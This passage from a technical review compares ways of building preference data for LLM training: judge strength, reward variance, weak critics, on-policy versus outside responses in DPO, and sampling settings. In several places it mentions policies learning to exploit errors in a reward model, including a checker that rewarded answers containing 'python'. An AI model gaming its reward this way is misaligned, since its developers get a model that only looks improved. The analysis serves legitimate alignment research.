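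If a judge can write good answers, a developer may do better to train on those answers than on the judge's verdicts about worse ones. But the experiment doesn't show that the judge has to be strong, because all the judges were strong and the main comparison changed the model that wrote the demonstrations.

Sharma and colleagues illustrated the choice with a toy problem that had 100 possible responses. The stronger model's responses centered on the 80th percentile of quality and the policy's on the 40th. They fitted a reward model to 500,000 judged pairs of the policy's responses and calculated the best policy for that reward model. This new policy was better than the original but much worse than one that imitated the stronger model.

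The outcome depends on the policy's reward variance. Suppose the scores of its responses follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and variance $v$. The best policy for the usual objective reweights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, and reweighting a bell curve in this way moves its mean to

$$m_{\text{new}} = m + \frac{v}{\beta}.$$

Imitation instead brings the policy to the stronger model's mean, whatever $v$ is. With a standard deviation of 0.2 and $\beta = 0.1$, judged training gains 0.4 points, or two standard deviations. That beats imitation if the stronger model's mean is less than 0.4 points above the original policy's. If it is one point above, $\beta$ would have to fall to 0.04 for judged training to match imitation, and the average response would have to be five standard deviations better than before. The original policy writes a response that good about once in 3.5 million tries. The million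 responses in 500,000 pairs would probably not include one, so the reward model would have to extrapolate to score such responses. Sharma and colleagues explain their toy result the same way. They say that the pairs contain no excellent responses to reinforce, and that lowering $\beta$ lets the policy exploit errors in the learned reward.

Pairs from a better policy did not solve this problem for Llama 7B. Its win rate was 45.0 percent after training on pairs with its own responses and 47.6 percent after training on pairs with Mistral 7B's responses. Mistral 7B reached 71.1 percent with its own responses and 68.5 percent with Llama 7B's. The standard errors were about 1.7 points, so the choice of base model mattered far more than the source of the responses. If Sharma and colleagues built these pairs as in their main experiments, one response in each pair still came from GPT-3.5, and the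 swap changed only the other response.

They limit their conclusion to AI feedback on instruction-following. Human feedback can be worth more than human demonstrations, because people usually find it easier to compare answers than to write them, and may prefer answers better than those they would take the trouble to write. They also expect AI feedback to work better when some of the responses are very good and the labels are accurate.

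Later results narrow the conclusion further. Geng and colleagues improved their policy more with DPO, using a small model's responses as the chosen ones, than with SFT on a much larger model's responses. But their policy had already been through SFT, whereas Sharma and colleagues started from base models. The two results are compatible if imitation brings most of its benefit early and comparisons help afterwards. A developer also can't use imitation if its policy is already as good as any model it could copy, or if its judge is a reward model or a checker that cannot write answers.

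### One policy under several reward models

In reinforcement learning, the judge determines both which response scores higher and how far apart the scores are. The theorems on reward variance imply that a policy can learn slowly from an accurate judge if the judge's scores are too close together. Razin and colleagues tested this by training the same policy under several judges. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small open model that had been through SFT. They used scores from ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, as a proxy for true quality because human ratings would have been expensive.

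Razin and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in the source of their training pairs, which ranged from responses written entirely by the policy to responses taken entirely from UltraFeedback, and so written by other models. ArmoRM's scores determined which response was better in every pair. The researchers then made a sixth judge by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order. They put all the judges on a common scale before measuring variance.

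| Judge | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
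| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy then trained for six passes through the prompts with RLOO, a policy gradient method. Although the squeezed judge never misranks a pair, true quality rose much more slowly under it than under less accurate judges. For the first couple of passes, true quality rose faster under a less accurate reward model than even under ArmoRM itself. With longer training, true quality under the less accurate judges levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, as the policy began to exploit their mistakes.

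After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the training score and at 0.83 with the rise in true quality. Accuracy correlated negatively with true quality, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's responses and −0.51 when measured on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with true quality, at 0.94.

These figures come from only six judges, and the squeezed one has a large influence because it combines the highest accuracy with the lowest variance. Razin and colleagues note that accuracy isn't always negatively related to progress. Among the five trained judges, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rise in the same order, so we can't tell from those five which matters more, and the evidence that accuracy isn't enough comes from the squeezed judge.

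A rough calculation combines the judge's accuracy and variance. To a first approximation, a small training step raises true quality in proportion to the covariance between the judge's scores and true quality. For a given policy, that covariance is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores times their correlation with true quality. If the scores and true quality both follow bell curves, an accuracy of $a$ implies a correlation of $\sin(\pi(a - \tfrac12))$. The judge trained only on the policy's responses has a correlation of about 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.79, for a product of 0.38. The product for the judge trained only on UltraFeedback is 0.15. The first judge therefore provides about 2.5 times as much useful signal, although its variance is only twice as high.

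The same calculation gives ArmoRM 0.51, so it should have been the best judge from the start. It wasn't, so the calculation must leave something out. The five trained judges may reward differences that the policy can learn easily, since Razin and colleagues built those judges from the same SFT model as the policy.

The table also shows that a judge is less accurate when trained on the wrong responses. The judge trained only on UltraFeedback was right about 76 percent of the time on that dataset and 59 percent of the time on the policy's responses. Razin and colleagues found that judges like this one trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Part of the drop in accuracy is probably because two responses from one small model are often close in quality. Even the judge trained entirely on such pairs got only 66 percent of them right. A judge trained on a mixture with 75 percent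 on-policy pairs was almost as accurate as that judge on the policy's responses and ten points more accurate on UltraFeedback.

A judge can also have high variance because it scores responses differently for reasons other than quality. In another set of experiments, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies under four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B was the least accurate of the four on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, with a score of 65.4 against 90.9 for the best. It produced the highest reward variance for every policy, and training on it raised the training score the most. True quality did not rise to match, because many of the differences it rewarded were not differences in quality.

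The most accurate judge wasn't always the best choice, and the best choice differed between policies. A developer can measure the variance in a judge's scores before training by scoring a few responses per prompt, but high variance is a good sign only if the judge also ranks the policy's own responses well.

### Small judges on fixed pairs

In DPO, the judge only chooses which response wins. In *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2025) tested how capable that judge has to be. They used about 100,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which each prompt comes with two responses and a crowd worker's choice between them. They trained a judge on the human labels for half the data and had it label the other half. They then trained the policy, OPT-1.3B, with SFT on the chosen responses and DPO on the pairs. A separate reward model scored the policy's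 answers to new prompts.

| Source of the labels | What the judge learned from | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | – | 4.63 |
| OPT-125M | Human labels | 4.84 |
| OPT-1.3B | Human labels | 4.78 |
| Llama-3-8B | Human labels | 4.91 |
| GPT-4 | Written instructions only | 4.52 |

Llama-3-8B is 64 times larger than OPT-125M, but its labels improved the policy's score by only 0.07. The policy can also be much larger than the judge. Mistral-7B scored 7.90 when trained on labels from OPT-125M and 7.19 when trained on human labels. However, policies trained on the two kinds of labels were about equally good when GPT-4 compared their answers directly, so there is more evidence that a tiny judge can match human labels than that it can beat them.

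GPT-4's low score is weak evidence about its ability to judge. The other three judges had learned from tens of thousands of labels for the same kind of data, while GPT-4 had only a written instruction. The comparison still suggests that training on the task can make up for a large difference in size.

OPT-125M succeeded even though it agreed with the crowd workers on only 60.6 percent of pairs, partly because most of the disagreements were about close pairs. Where the judge and the workers agreed, the chosen response scored 2.27 points higher than the rejected one on average. Where they disagreed, the judge's choice scored 0.36 points lower than the workers' choice on average, and it was the better response in 44.3 percent of cases. GPT-4 was also less consistent on the disputed pairs. When Tao and Li asked it about each pair ten times, an average of 66 percent of its answers matched its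 majority verdict on the disputed pairs, compared with 84 percent on the others. These results fit the bell-curve model of a judge. Errors on close pairs do little harm because the response that wins by mistake is nearly as good.

The human labels also contain errors, because the person who gave each one may have been careless or had unusual tastes. A judge that learns from many labels can average out the random part of these errors, which may be why its labels were at least as useful as the human ones.

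Tao and Li also trained the policy on only the pairs where OPT-125M contradicted the crowd workers, using OPT-125M's choices as the labels. This comes close to training on deliberately wrong labels. The policy scored 4.01, up from about 2.2 before any fine-tuning. This increase was more than two-thirds of the gain from the full dataset, even though the subset was smaller and its chosen responses were slightly worse than the rejected ones. Training on only the pairs where OPT-125M and the workers agreed gave 4.78, slightly less than training on the full dataset.

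Much of the improvement probably came from SFT on reasonable dialogue, which helps a model with only pretraining whichever response the judge prefers. This weakens the finding about judge size, because if most of the gain doesn't depend on the labels, even a large difference between two judges would change the final score only slightly. Starting with a policy that had already been through SFT would give a more sensitive test.

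Tao and Li's result is consistent with that of Sharma and colleagues because the two experiments changed different things. In HH-RLHF the responses were fixed, so a stronger judge could improve only the labels, and many of the pairs were easy to label. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, a stronger model could also write responses, which added better ones to the data. GPT-4o's labels also did no better than the rule of preferring the larger model. In both this case and HH-RLHF, the paired responses differed enough that better labels could add little.

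A small judge is riskier in reinforcement learning than in DPO on fixed pairs. During reinforcement learning, the policy can learn to write answers that the judge wrongly rewards, as with the checker that rewarded answers containing "python". In Tao and Li's setup, the judge labels each pair once, before training, so the policy can't search for the judge's mistakes.

### Judges trained on older generators

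Developers release new models more often than they rebuild their judges, so a judge may have been trained on responses much weaker than those it now compares. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured the effect on DeepScaleR, a set of olympiad-style math problems. They divided nine generators into a weaker, mostly older group, whose members solved 17 to 26 percent of the problems, and a stronger group, whose members solved 42 to 50 percent.

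Each pair had one correct and one incorrect answer from the same generator, so a judge could not find the correct answer by recognizing which model had written it. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 8 to 24 billion parameters as judges, using SFT, DPO or both. They trained each of the nine combinations of model and method separately on the weaker and the stronger generators' responses.

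All nine judges trained on the weaker generators' responses were less accurate on the stronger generators' responses, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Training on the stronger generators' responses instead improved accuracy on those responses in all nine cases, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. SFT alone brought the smallest improvements.

Eight of the nine judges trained on the stronger generators were more accurate on those generators' responses than on the weaker generators' responses. If better generators made mistakes that were much harder to spot, these judges should have been less accurate on the stronger responses. They seem to have done better on the kind of responses they had learned from, as in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

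The loss was smaller in the other direction. When tested on the weaker generators' responses, judges trained on the stronger generators' responses did at most 3.3 points worse than judges trained on the weaker generators' responses, and in three of nine cases they did slightly better. A developer who wants to add a weaker generator can therefore probably use a judge trained on current models. However, the result covers only pairs in which both responses come from the same generator. When they come from different generators, differences in style can also mislead the judge.

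Developers can update an existing judge instead of retraining one from scratch. Singh and colleagues further trained the three judges that had learned from the weaker generators' responses with DPO, this time using responses from the stronger generators. When tested on the stronger generators' responses, two of the three came within a point of judges trained only on those responses, and the third was 3.3 points behind.

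New questions often caused a larger problem than new generators. Singh and colleagues tested each judge on new responses to questions from its training set and on responses to questions it had never seen. Accuracy was lower on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by as much as 10.2 points. A developer who checks a judge on familiar questions could therefore overestimate how well it will do on new ones. The general pattern was the same on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields.

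Singh and colleagues did not train policies with these judges, so the effect of a few points of accuracy on the final model remains uncertain. If accuracy fell from 76 to 72 percent and the errors were random, DPO would need about 1.4 times as many pairs, according to the scaling in Im and Li's theorem. Most developers could afford that. But an outdated judge's errors may not be random. If it consistently accepts a kind of wrong argument that only newer models make, more pairs will reinforce the mistake.

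### Weak models as critics

A model too weak to pick the better of two answers may still be able to point out that an answer skips a step. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used weak models in this way. The strong model writes an answer, the weak model comments on it, and the strong model uses the comment to revise its answer. The weak model doesn't have to solve the problem, choose between answers or give a score.

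They first tested this without any training. The strong model was Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, and the critic was Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, comments raised the share of questions answered correctly on the first try only slightly, from 50.5 to 52.0 percent. Coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct answer, rose more, from 83.8 to 90.4 percent with 16 tries. On IFEval, the first-try score rose from 61.6 to 72.1 percent.

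Some of these gains may come from the second attempt rather than the comment, because the strong model wrote each answer only once when it had no critic. To measure the effect of the comments themselves, Jin and colleagues reused some of them with other answers to the same question. When available, the "best" comments were ones that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the "worst" were ones that had turned a right answer into a wrong one.

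| Coverage with 16 tries | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No comment or revision | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| Worst comment | 83.3% | 88.0% |
| Random comment | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| A new comment on each answer | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| Best comment | 92.4% | 90.9% |

On IFEval, even the worst comments preserved more than three-quarters of the gain, so revising the answer probably helped more than the critic's comments did. On GPQA Diamond, the worst comments removed the whole benefit. Jin and colleagues used the known answers to sort the comments into best and worst, which somewhat exaggerates the difference between the two groups. Still, the result suggests that a weak critic can do harm on hard questions if nobody filters its comments.

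For training, they therefore added a filter that keeps a comment only if it is relevant and useful and the strong model's revised answer is correct. They then train the policy, without the comment in its prompt, to match the probabilities it gives each token when the comment is included, so it learns to write as if it had seen the comment. After every update, the policy writes new answers and the weak model writes new comments on them.

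With Phi-4 as the policy, the average score on IFEval rose from 61.6 to 68.7 percent and was still at that level at the end of training. The results on science questions were much less stable. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 129 questions, with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base as critic, and tested it on 121 others. Accuracy rose from 38.2 percent to a peak of 42.7 percent, then fell to 39.3 percent by the last epoch. They report the peak, but they selected it using the same 121 test questions, so the final gain of about one point is the safer estimate.

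The filter also limits how much the method can help a developer with only weak supervision, because the developer needs known answers or a reliable checker to tell whether a revision is correct. That checker could also judge answers in ordinary reinforcement learning, and Jin and colleagues' main results do not include that comparison. The weak critic may still be useful when the policy fails a problem on every try, since ordinary reinforcement learning then has no correct answer to reinforce. If a comment leads the strong model to its first correct revision, the checker can distinguish that revision from the original answer, which gives the policy something to learn from.

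## Experiments comparing a model's own responses with another's

Responses from another generator can differ more in quality than the policy's own, but the policy may not be able to learn from the difference. A weaker generator makes some mistakes that the policy never makes, so training against them may not change what the policy writes. A stronger generator writes good answers that the policy can't yet produce. In both cases, DPO trains the policy on text that it is very unlikely to write.

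### How DPO treats unlikely responses

Suppose the rejected response comes from a weaker generator, and the policy would initially write it once in a million tries. If training makes it ten billion times rarer, its implicit reward falls by 2.3 with $\beta = 0.1$. The factor $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$ in the DPO step then drops from 0.5 to 0.09, so the pair loses about four-fifths of its influence on training, although the policy's answers have barely changed. The same problem can occur when the chosen response comes from a stronger generator. If its probability rises from one in $10^{16}$ to one in a million, the pair loses just as much influence, as if the preference were mostly learned, but the policy will still almost never write that response.

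*P$^2$-DPO* (2026), a method for models that answer questions about images, relies partly on a stronger claim, that the gradient vanishes when the reference model almost never writes the chosen response, because the tiny probability in the denominator makes the implicit reward enormous. But the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the numerator is just as tiny and the first step is full size. The gradient shrinks only later, as in the example above.

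DPO can even make the chosen response less likely, as it did in two of Geng and colleagues' runs with large Qwen models. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. A small DPO step moves the parameters along $g_w - g_l$, so

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \propto \|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l, \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \propto g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2.$$

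The chosen response's change minus the rejected one's is $\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, so the chosen response always becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. But both become less likely if the overlap $g_w \cdot g_l$ is greater than $\|g_w\|^2$ and less than $\|g_l\|^2$. For example, if $g_w$ has length 1, $g_l$ has length 2.5 and the overlap is 1.5, the chosen response's change is −0.5 and the rejected one's is −4.75. The lost probability goes to other text, which no judge has checked.

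Both responses can lose probability only if the rejected one has the longer gradient, and unlikely responses tend to have long gradients. At the model's raw outputs, the gradient for a token with a probability of 90 percent has a length of at most 0.14, compared with at least about 1 for a token with a probability near zero. Pairing one of the policy's own responses with an unlikely one from a weaker generator therefore makes it easier for both to lose probability, if they are similar enough for their gradients to overlap.

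Pairs can also interfere with each other. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) analyzed a DPO step, ignoring how changing one response affects others, and found that a response becomes more likely whenever it wins more often than the policy's implicit rewards predict. A chosen response that appears in only one pair always wins, so it should always become more likely. They tested this on 64 prompts, with chosen and rejected responses from GPT-4o. A step on a single pair made the chosen response and a paraphrase of it more likely, and the rejected response less likely. A step on all the pairs together made many chosen responses less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute this to similarities between responses in different pairs, because lowering the probability of one response can also lower that of similar ones. The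 policy wrote none of these responses, so the test doesn't show whether its own would have been less affected.

### A simplified model of sampling quality

To study the generator's effect without this interference, Kim and colleagues replaced text with numbers. A prompt is a list of numbers $x$, the ideal response is the single number $w^{*\top}x$, and the reward is minus the squared distance from the ideal. The policy's responses follow a bell curve with mean $w^\top x$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Training runs in rounds, and each round's policy is the reference model for the next. If the pairs cover every possible response and each round reaches the minimum of the DPO loss, the weights after $t$ rounds are

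$$w_t = w^* + \frac{\beta}{\beta + 2t\sigma_0^2}\,(w_0 - w^*).$$

With $\beta = 2$ and $\sigma_0 = 1$, half the original error remains after one round, a third after two and a tenth after nine. The variance of the policy's responses shrinks by the same factor, so each round removes a smaller share of the remaining error. The formula doesn't depend on the generator, so given unlimited data, a better generator only gets the policy to the same result sooner.

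The generator can speed up training by supplying good responses more often. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of ordinary samples with pairs in which one response was the best of $K$ samples from the policy. When the policy's mean is many standard deviations from the ideal, taking the best of eight makes the gradient larger. By their formula, it also raises the curvature of the loss by about 70 percent, which helps optimization too. When the policy is close to the ideal, the best sample lies near the policy's mean, and the curvature is lower than with ordinary sampling. In a simulation with 32-dimensional prompts, best-of-eight sampling approached the ideal weights faster than ordinary sampling and ended with a smaller error.

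A worse second response also increases the distance between the two responses, but it can point the update in the wrong direction. Suppose the ideal answer is 10 and the policy's answers center on 0. If the policy writes 1 and −1, the judge chooses 1, and the update moves the policy up toward 10. Now replace −1 with a weaker generator's answer of 25. The judge again correctly chooses 1, which is 9 away from the ideal, while 25 is 15 away. But the update toward 1 and away from 25 moves the policy's answers down, when they were already too low.

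### Own pairs against outside pairs

Early comparisons favored the trained model's own responses. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) attribute this finding to Tajwar and colleagues (2024) and Tang and colleagues (2024), but note that Tang and colleagues found the smallest advantage on general chat. Other studies had found little or no advantage, but some had changed the training method as well as the data.

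Li and Khashabi used DPO throughout and changed only the source of the responses. They took 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and compared two kinds of response pairs. One kind used two responses from UltraFeedback's pool of strong and weak models, and the other used the best and worst of several samples from the model being trained. The same reward model labelled both kinds. Overall, the two sources worked almost equally well. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 24.4 to 27.9 with the pool's responses and to 27.3 with its own. Tülu-3-8B-SFT rose from 8.5 to 14.2 with the pool's responses and to 15.2 with its own.

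The type of task made more difference. With Llama, own pairs were ahead by 5.7 points on math prompts and 7.0 on coding prompts, while outside pairs were ahead by 2.9 points on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. Longer answers did not explain the pattern. These differences are uncertain, since AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts across all categories and scores even math answers by a language model's preferences. A plausible explanation is that when a policy solves a math problem several times, its correct and incorrect solutions differ at the steps where it tends to go wrong. Its poems, however, may all have the same style, in which case only another model's poems would provide a different one.

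The policy's starting level can matter much more. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained five models with DPO for two rounds, using either UltraFeedback's responses or the policy's own in each round. A small preference model labelled all the pairs and also compared the policy's responses with UltraFeedback's. The second column of the table gives the share of these comparisons that the policy won, and the other columns give the change in AlpacaEval 2 score from one round of training.

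| Policy at the start of the round | Own responses preferred | Outside pairs | Own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 62% | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr-7B after SFT | 40% | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr-7B after a round on outside pairs | 66% | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Zephyr-7B after a round on own pairs | 58% | +8.5 | +5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | +1.8 | −0.6 |
| Phi-2 | 23% | +0.2 | −1.6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 22% | −0.5 | −0.8 |

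Zephyr reached 33.3 points when it trained on outside pairs first and its own second, but only 19.2 with its own pairs in both rounds. Sun and colleagues propose using outside pairs while the judge prefers the outside responses, then switching to the policy's own pairs when the judge prefers the policy's responses. They tested five models from three starting points each, and following this rule meant training on the better source in 14 of the 15 cases, although the two sources sometimes differed by less than a point. The exception was Zephyr after a round on its own pairs.

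Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, found the same pattern with a single strong generator, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Its pairs improved an SFT-only version of Mistral-7B more than that model's own pairs did. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it, which had already had more post-training, learned more from their own pairs. This result fits poorly with Sun and colleagues' rule, because the 72B model presumably wrote better responses than either of them. A policy whose way of responding is already established may learn more from its own responses even when better ones are available.

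These results give little support for using weaker generators. Under Sun and colleagues' rule, a developer uses outside responses only when they are usually better than the policy's own. Li and Khashabi also tried keeping only part of the UltraFeedback data. Selecting the pairs with the highest total quality worked better than selecting those with the widest quality gap, except when they kept half of the data.

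Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on pairs written entirely by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose responses were better on average but less varied than UltraFeedback's. In the first round, Llama's pairs raised Zephyr's score by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the UltraFeedback pool. After a first round on the pool, a second round on Llama's pairs added 8.6 points, while a second on the pool added only 3.0. Sun and colleagues conclude that a policy benefits from diversity early in training and from quality later. But a pool of strong and weak models probably also contains wider quality gaps than one model's samples, so the pool's first-round advantage may come from those gaps rather than from diversity.

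It is also uncertain how much more a model gains from its own pairs than from another model's. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained three times as much from its own pairs in Sun and colleagues' experiment, while the closely related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained about equally from both sources in Li and Khashabi's. The two experiments used the same prompts and benchmark but different judges and training settings, and Li and Khashabi caution that they could not search all the settings thoroughly.

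### Pairs that combine sources

A pair can also contain one response from the policy and one from another model. The effect depends on which side the policy's response is on. A policy's probabilities always sum to one, so the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over its own responses is zero. At the start of DPO the factor in front of every pair is the same. If the policy's ordinary samples are always the rejected responses, their pushes therefore cancel on average in the first step, and what remains is

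$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big],$$

which is an SFT step on the other model's responses. Pan and colleagues proved that this remains approximately true later in training if $\beta$ is small and the policy keeps writing new rejected responses, as it did in their comparison of DPO with plain SFT.

When the policy's ordinary samples are always chosen over a weaker model's responses, the effects of the chosen responses cancel out instead, so the first step only pushes the policy away from the weaker model's writing. This can still help if the policy shares some of the weaker model's faults. Geng and colleagues found a gain of 0.4 points from such pairs, which suggests the help can be small. A judge changes this because it can select which of the policy's responses to reinforce.

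Kim and colleagues tested selected responses of this kind on Tülu-3-8B-SFT. The policy wrote 16 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a reward model picked the best response from among these and the original chosen one. They kept the original rejected response, which came from another model. A second round used new samples from the trained policy. To compare two policies, they had each write eight responses per prompt and used the same reward model to compare the best response from each. The first-round policy beat a policy trained on the original pairs 52.7 percent of the time, and the second-round policy beat that same baseline 58.6 percent of the time.

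In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the second-round policy scored lower than the policy trained on the original pairs, with 77.0 against 80.5 on GSM8K and 68.6 against 76.2 on IFEval, while the reward model's scores kept rising. The first round did not hurt performance on either benchmark. Kim and colleagues report no sign of reward hacking and describe performance on standard benchmarks as largely stable, which seems too favorable for the second round. Since the reward model both selected the training data and scored the test, the IFEval drop is a reason to doubt that the second-round policy was better overall.

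Adding a small number of the policy's own rejected responses worked better in one of Pan and colleagues' experiments, also on Tülu-3-8B-SFT. They started with outside pairs and replaced 10 percent of them with pairs whose rejected responses came from the policy. With high-quality chosen responses, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 and GSM8K from 80.8 to 82.2. With low-quality chosen responses, AlpacaEval 2 rose only from 25.8 to 27.7. Replacing 20 percent brought no further gain in either case. The larger gain probably did not come from the rejected responses being worse, because replacing the outside rejected responses with the worst available ones had raised AlpacaEval 2 only to 36.5. The policy seems to have learned something from rejecting its own mistakes that it could not learn from other models' mistakes.

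Li and Khashabi got the best results by drawing equally from both sources, without using more pairs in total. This raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT to 20.6 on AlpacaEval 2, more than five points above either source alone, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 29.4. For both models, the mixture also had the highest average on eight other benchmarks. Keeping only the best 40 percent of the outside pairs in the mixture improved the AlpacaEval result further, so the benefit probably didn't come from the weakest responses in the pool.

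Wang and colleagues had two models write each response. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote the first two, four or eight tokens, and the model being trained wrote the rest at a slightly lower temperature than usual, which kept its part close to what it would normally write. A reward model then picked the best and worst of five responses. Even these few tokens from Qwen raised the responses' scores, and DPO worked better on the resulting pairs than on pairs from either model alone. Gemma-2-9B-it reached a win rate of 60.8 percent on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts.

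### When a weaker outside generator is useful

The policy's own samples are usually the better choice when the policy already writes responses about as good as the outside ones and its samples still vary in quality. Samples often vary in math and programming, where the same policy can solve a problem on one try and fail on the next. They can also vary on long tasks. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains an agent to research questions over many steps, builds about 21,000 pairs from the agent's own best and worst attempts.

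Responses from another model are more useful when the policy's own are poor or too similar. If they are poor, the policy mainly needs better responses for the chosen side, which a weaker generator can't supply. If they are good but nearly identical, a weaker generator can supply the rejected side, and its mistakes should be ones that the policy still makes on other prompts. A developer can partly check this by measuring the probability the policy assigns to the weaker model's responses. Wang and colleagues used a measure of this kind, adjusted for how certain the policy is about each token, which usually exceeds 0.9 for a policy's own responses and is below 0.6 for another model's. If the weaker model's responses score close to the policy's own, the update is less likely to be wasted on text that the policy would never write, though a high score doesn't prove that the two models make the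 same mistakes.

A more direct test would keep the chosen responses fixed and compare using the policy's own worst samples as the rejected responses with using a weaker model's responses of the same quality. Pan and colleagues came closest to this when they replaced 10 percent of the data, and their result favors the policy's own mistakes. But their outside responses came from a mixture of models, so the result may not hold for a weaker generator chosen for its similarity to the policy.

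## Experiments on sampling settings, diversity and compute

A developer who wants both good and bad responses can sometimes get them from a single model. The model writes more varied text at a higher temperature, and a larger set of samples is more likely to include unusually good and bad ones. The developer can also choose which samples to pair and which prompts to sample responses for. Extra samples take computing time, but a smaller generator can save some of it.

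### Temperature

A language model gives each possible next token $i$ a probability $p_i$. Sampling at temperature $T$ changes that probability to

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 90, 9 and 1 percent at $T = 1$. At $T = 0.7$ they have 96.3, 3.6 and 0.16 percent, and at $T = 1.5$ they have 79, 17 and 3.9 percent.

These changes add up over a long response. Suppose the least likely token is a mistake that ruins the answer, and each response contains 100 choices like this one. The policy answers correctly 86 percent of the time at $T = 0.7$, 37 percent at $T = 1$ and 2 percent at $T = 1.5$. With right-or-wrong scores, the reward variance is 0.12, 0.23 and 0.02, respectively. A higher temperature increases variance only until nearly every response fails and the scores tie again. If the policy already fails a prompt almost every time,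 a higher temperature mostly adds new mistakes, which may be why Razin and colleagues gained little from adjusting it.

Unlike a weaker model's mistakes, high-temperature mistakes don't come with another model's formatting habits, so style is less of a shortcut for telling good responses from bad ones. But many of them are slips the policy would rarely make at its normal temperature, and training against those may not improve its ordinary answers.

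Developers sample responses for preference pairs at different temperatures. The temperature was 0.7 in Guo and colleagues' work, 0.8 in *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) and 1.0 in the recipe in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026). Each project kept its temperature fixed, and their results can't be compared because nearly everything else differed too.

### More samples and the choice of pair

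The usual way to build a pair from one model is to sample several responses, score them, and pair the best with the worst. The LLM-jp-4 recipe does this with four responses and a judge that gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10. The recipe also drops any pair in which one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that length predicts the label less well.

Drawing more samples widens the gap between the best and worst scores, but slowly. If scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of two samples are 1.1 standard deviations apart on average. The gap is 2.3 standard deviations with five samples, 3.7 with 20 and about 5.9 with 400. Going from five samples to 400 takes 80 times as much compute and makes the gap about 2.5 times as wide.

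Xiao and colleagues tested whether a wider gap between the best and worst responses improves training. They sampled responses to UltraFeedback prompts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored them with ArmoRM and trained the same model with DPO on the best and worst response to each prompt. The model's AlpacaEval 2 score was 23.8 before training. After training, it was 31.9 with two samples per prompt, 45.2 with five, 46.9 with 20, 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400.

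To find out why, they tried other pairs. For each prompt, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the scores and picked seven responses: the best, the worst, the one closest to the mean, and those closest to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairs, with 200 samples per prompt, and repeated some of the runs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 scores from the repeated runs.

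| Rejected response | Best response chosen | Response two deviations above the mean chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| Two deviations below the mean | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| One deviation below | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| At the mean | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| One deviation above | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| Two deviations above | 28.4 | – |

Two very good responses make a poor training pair, as the theory of quality gaps predicts. Using the very worst response as the rejected one is also a mistake. Between these extremes, the choice of rejected response matters little if the preferred response is the best one, so Xiao and colleagues' claim that it is crucial to reject a response two standard deviations below the mean seems too strong. Pan and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Khaki and colleagues (2024), in which pairing the best response with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst.

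The worst response caused a surprisingly large drop of seven points in the benchmark. If scores followed a bell curve, the worst of 400 responses would lie about three standard deviations below the mean, only one standard deviation below a position that worked well. The drop suggests that real scores include more extreme outliers than a bell curve does.

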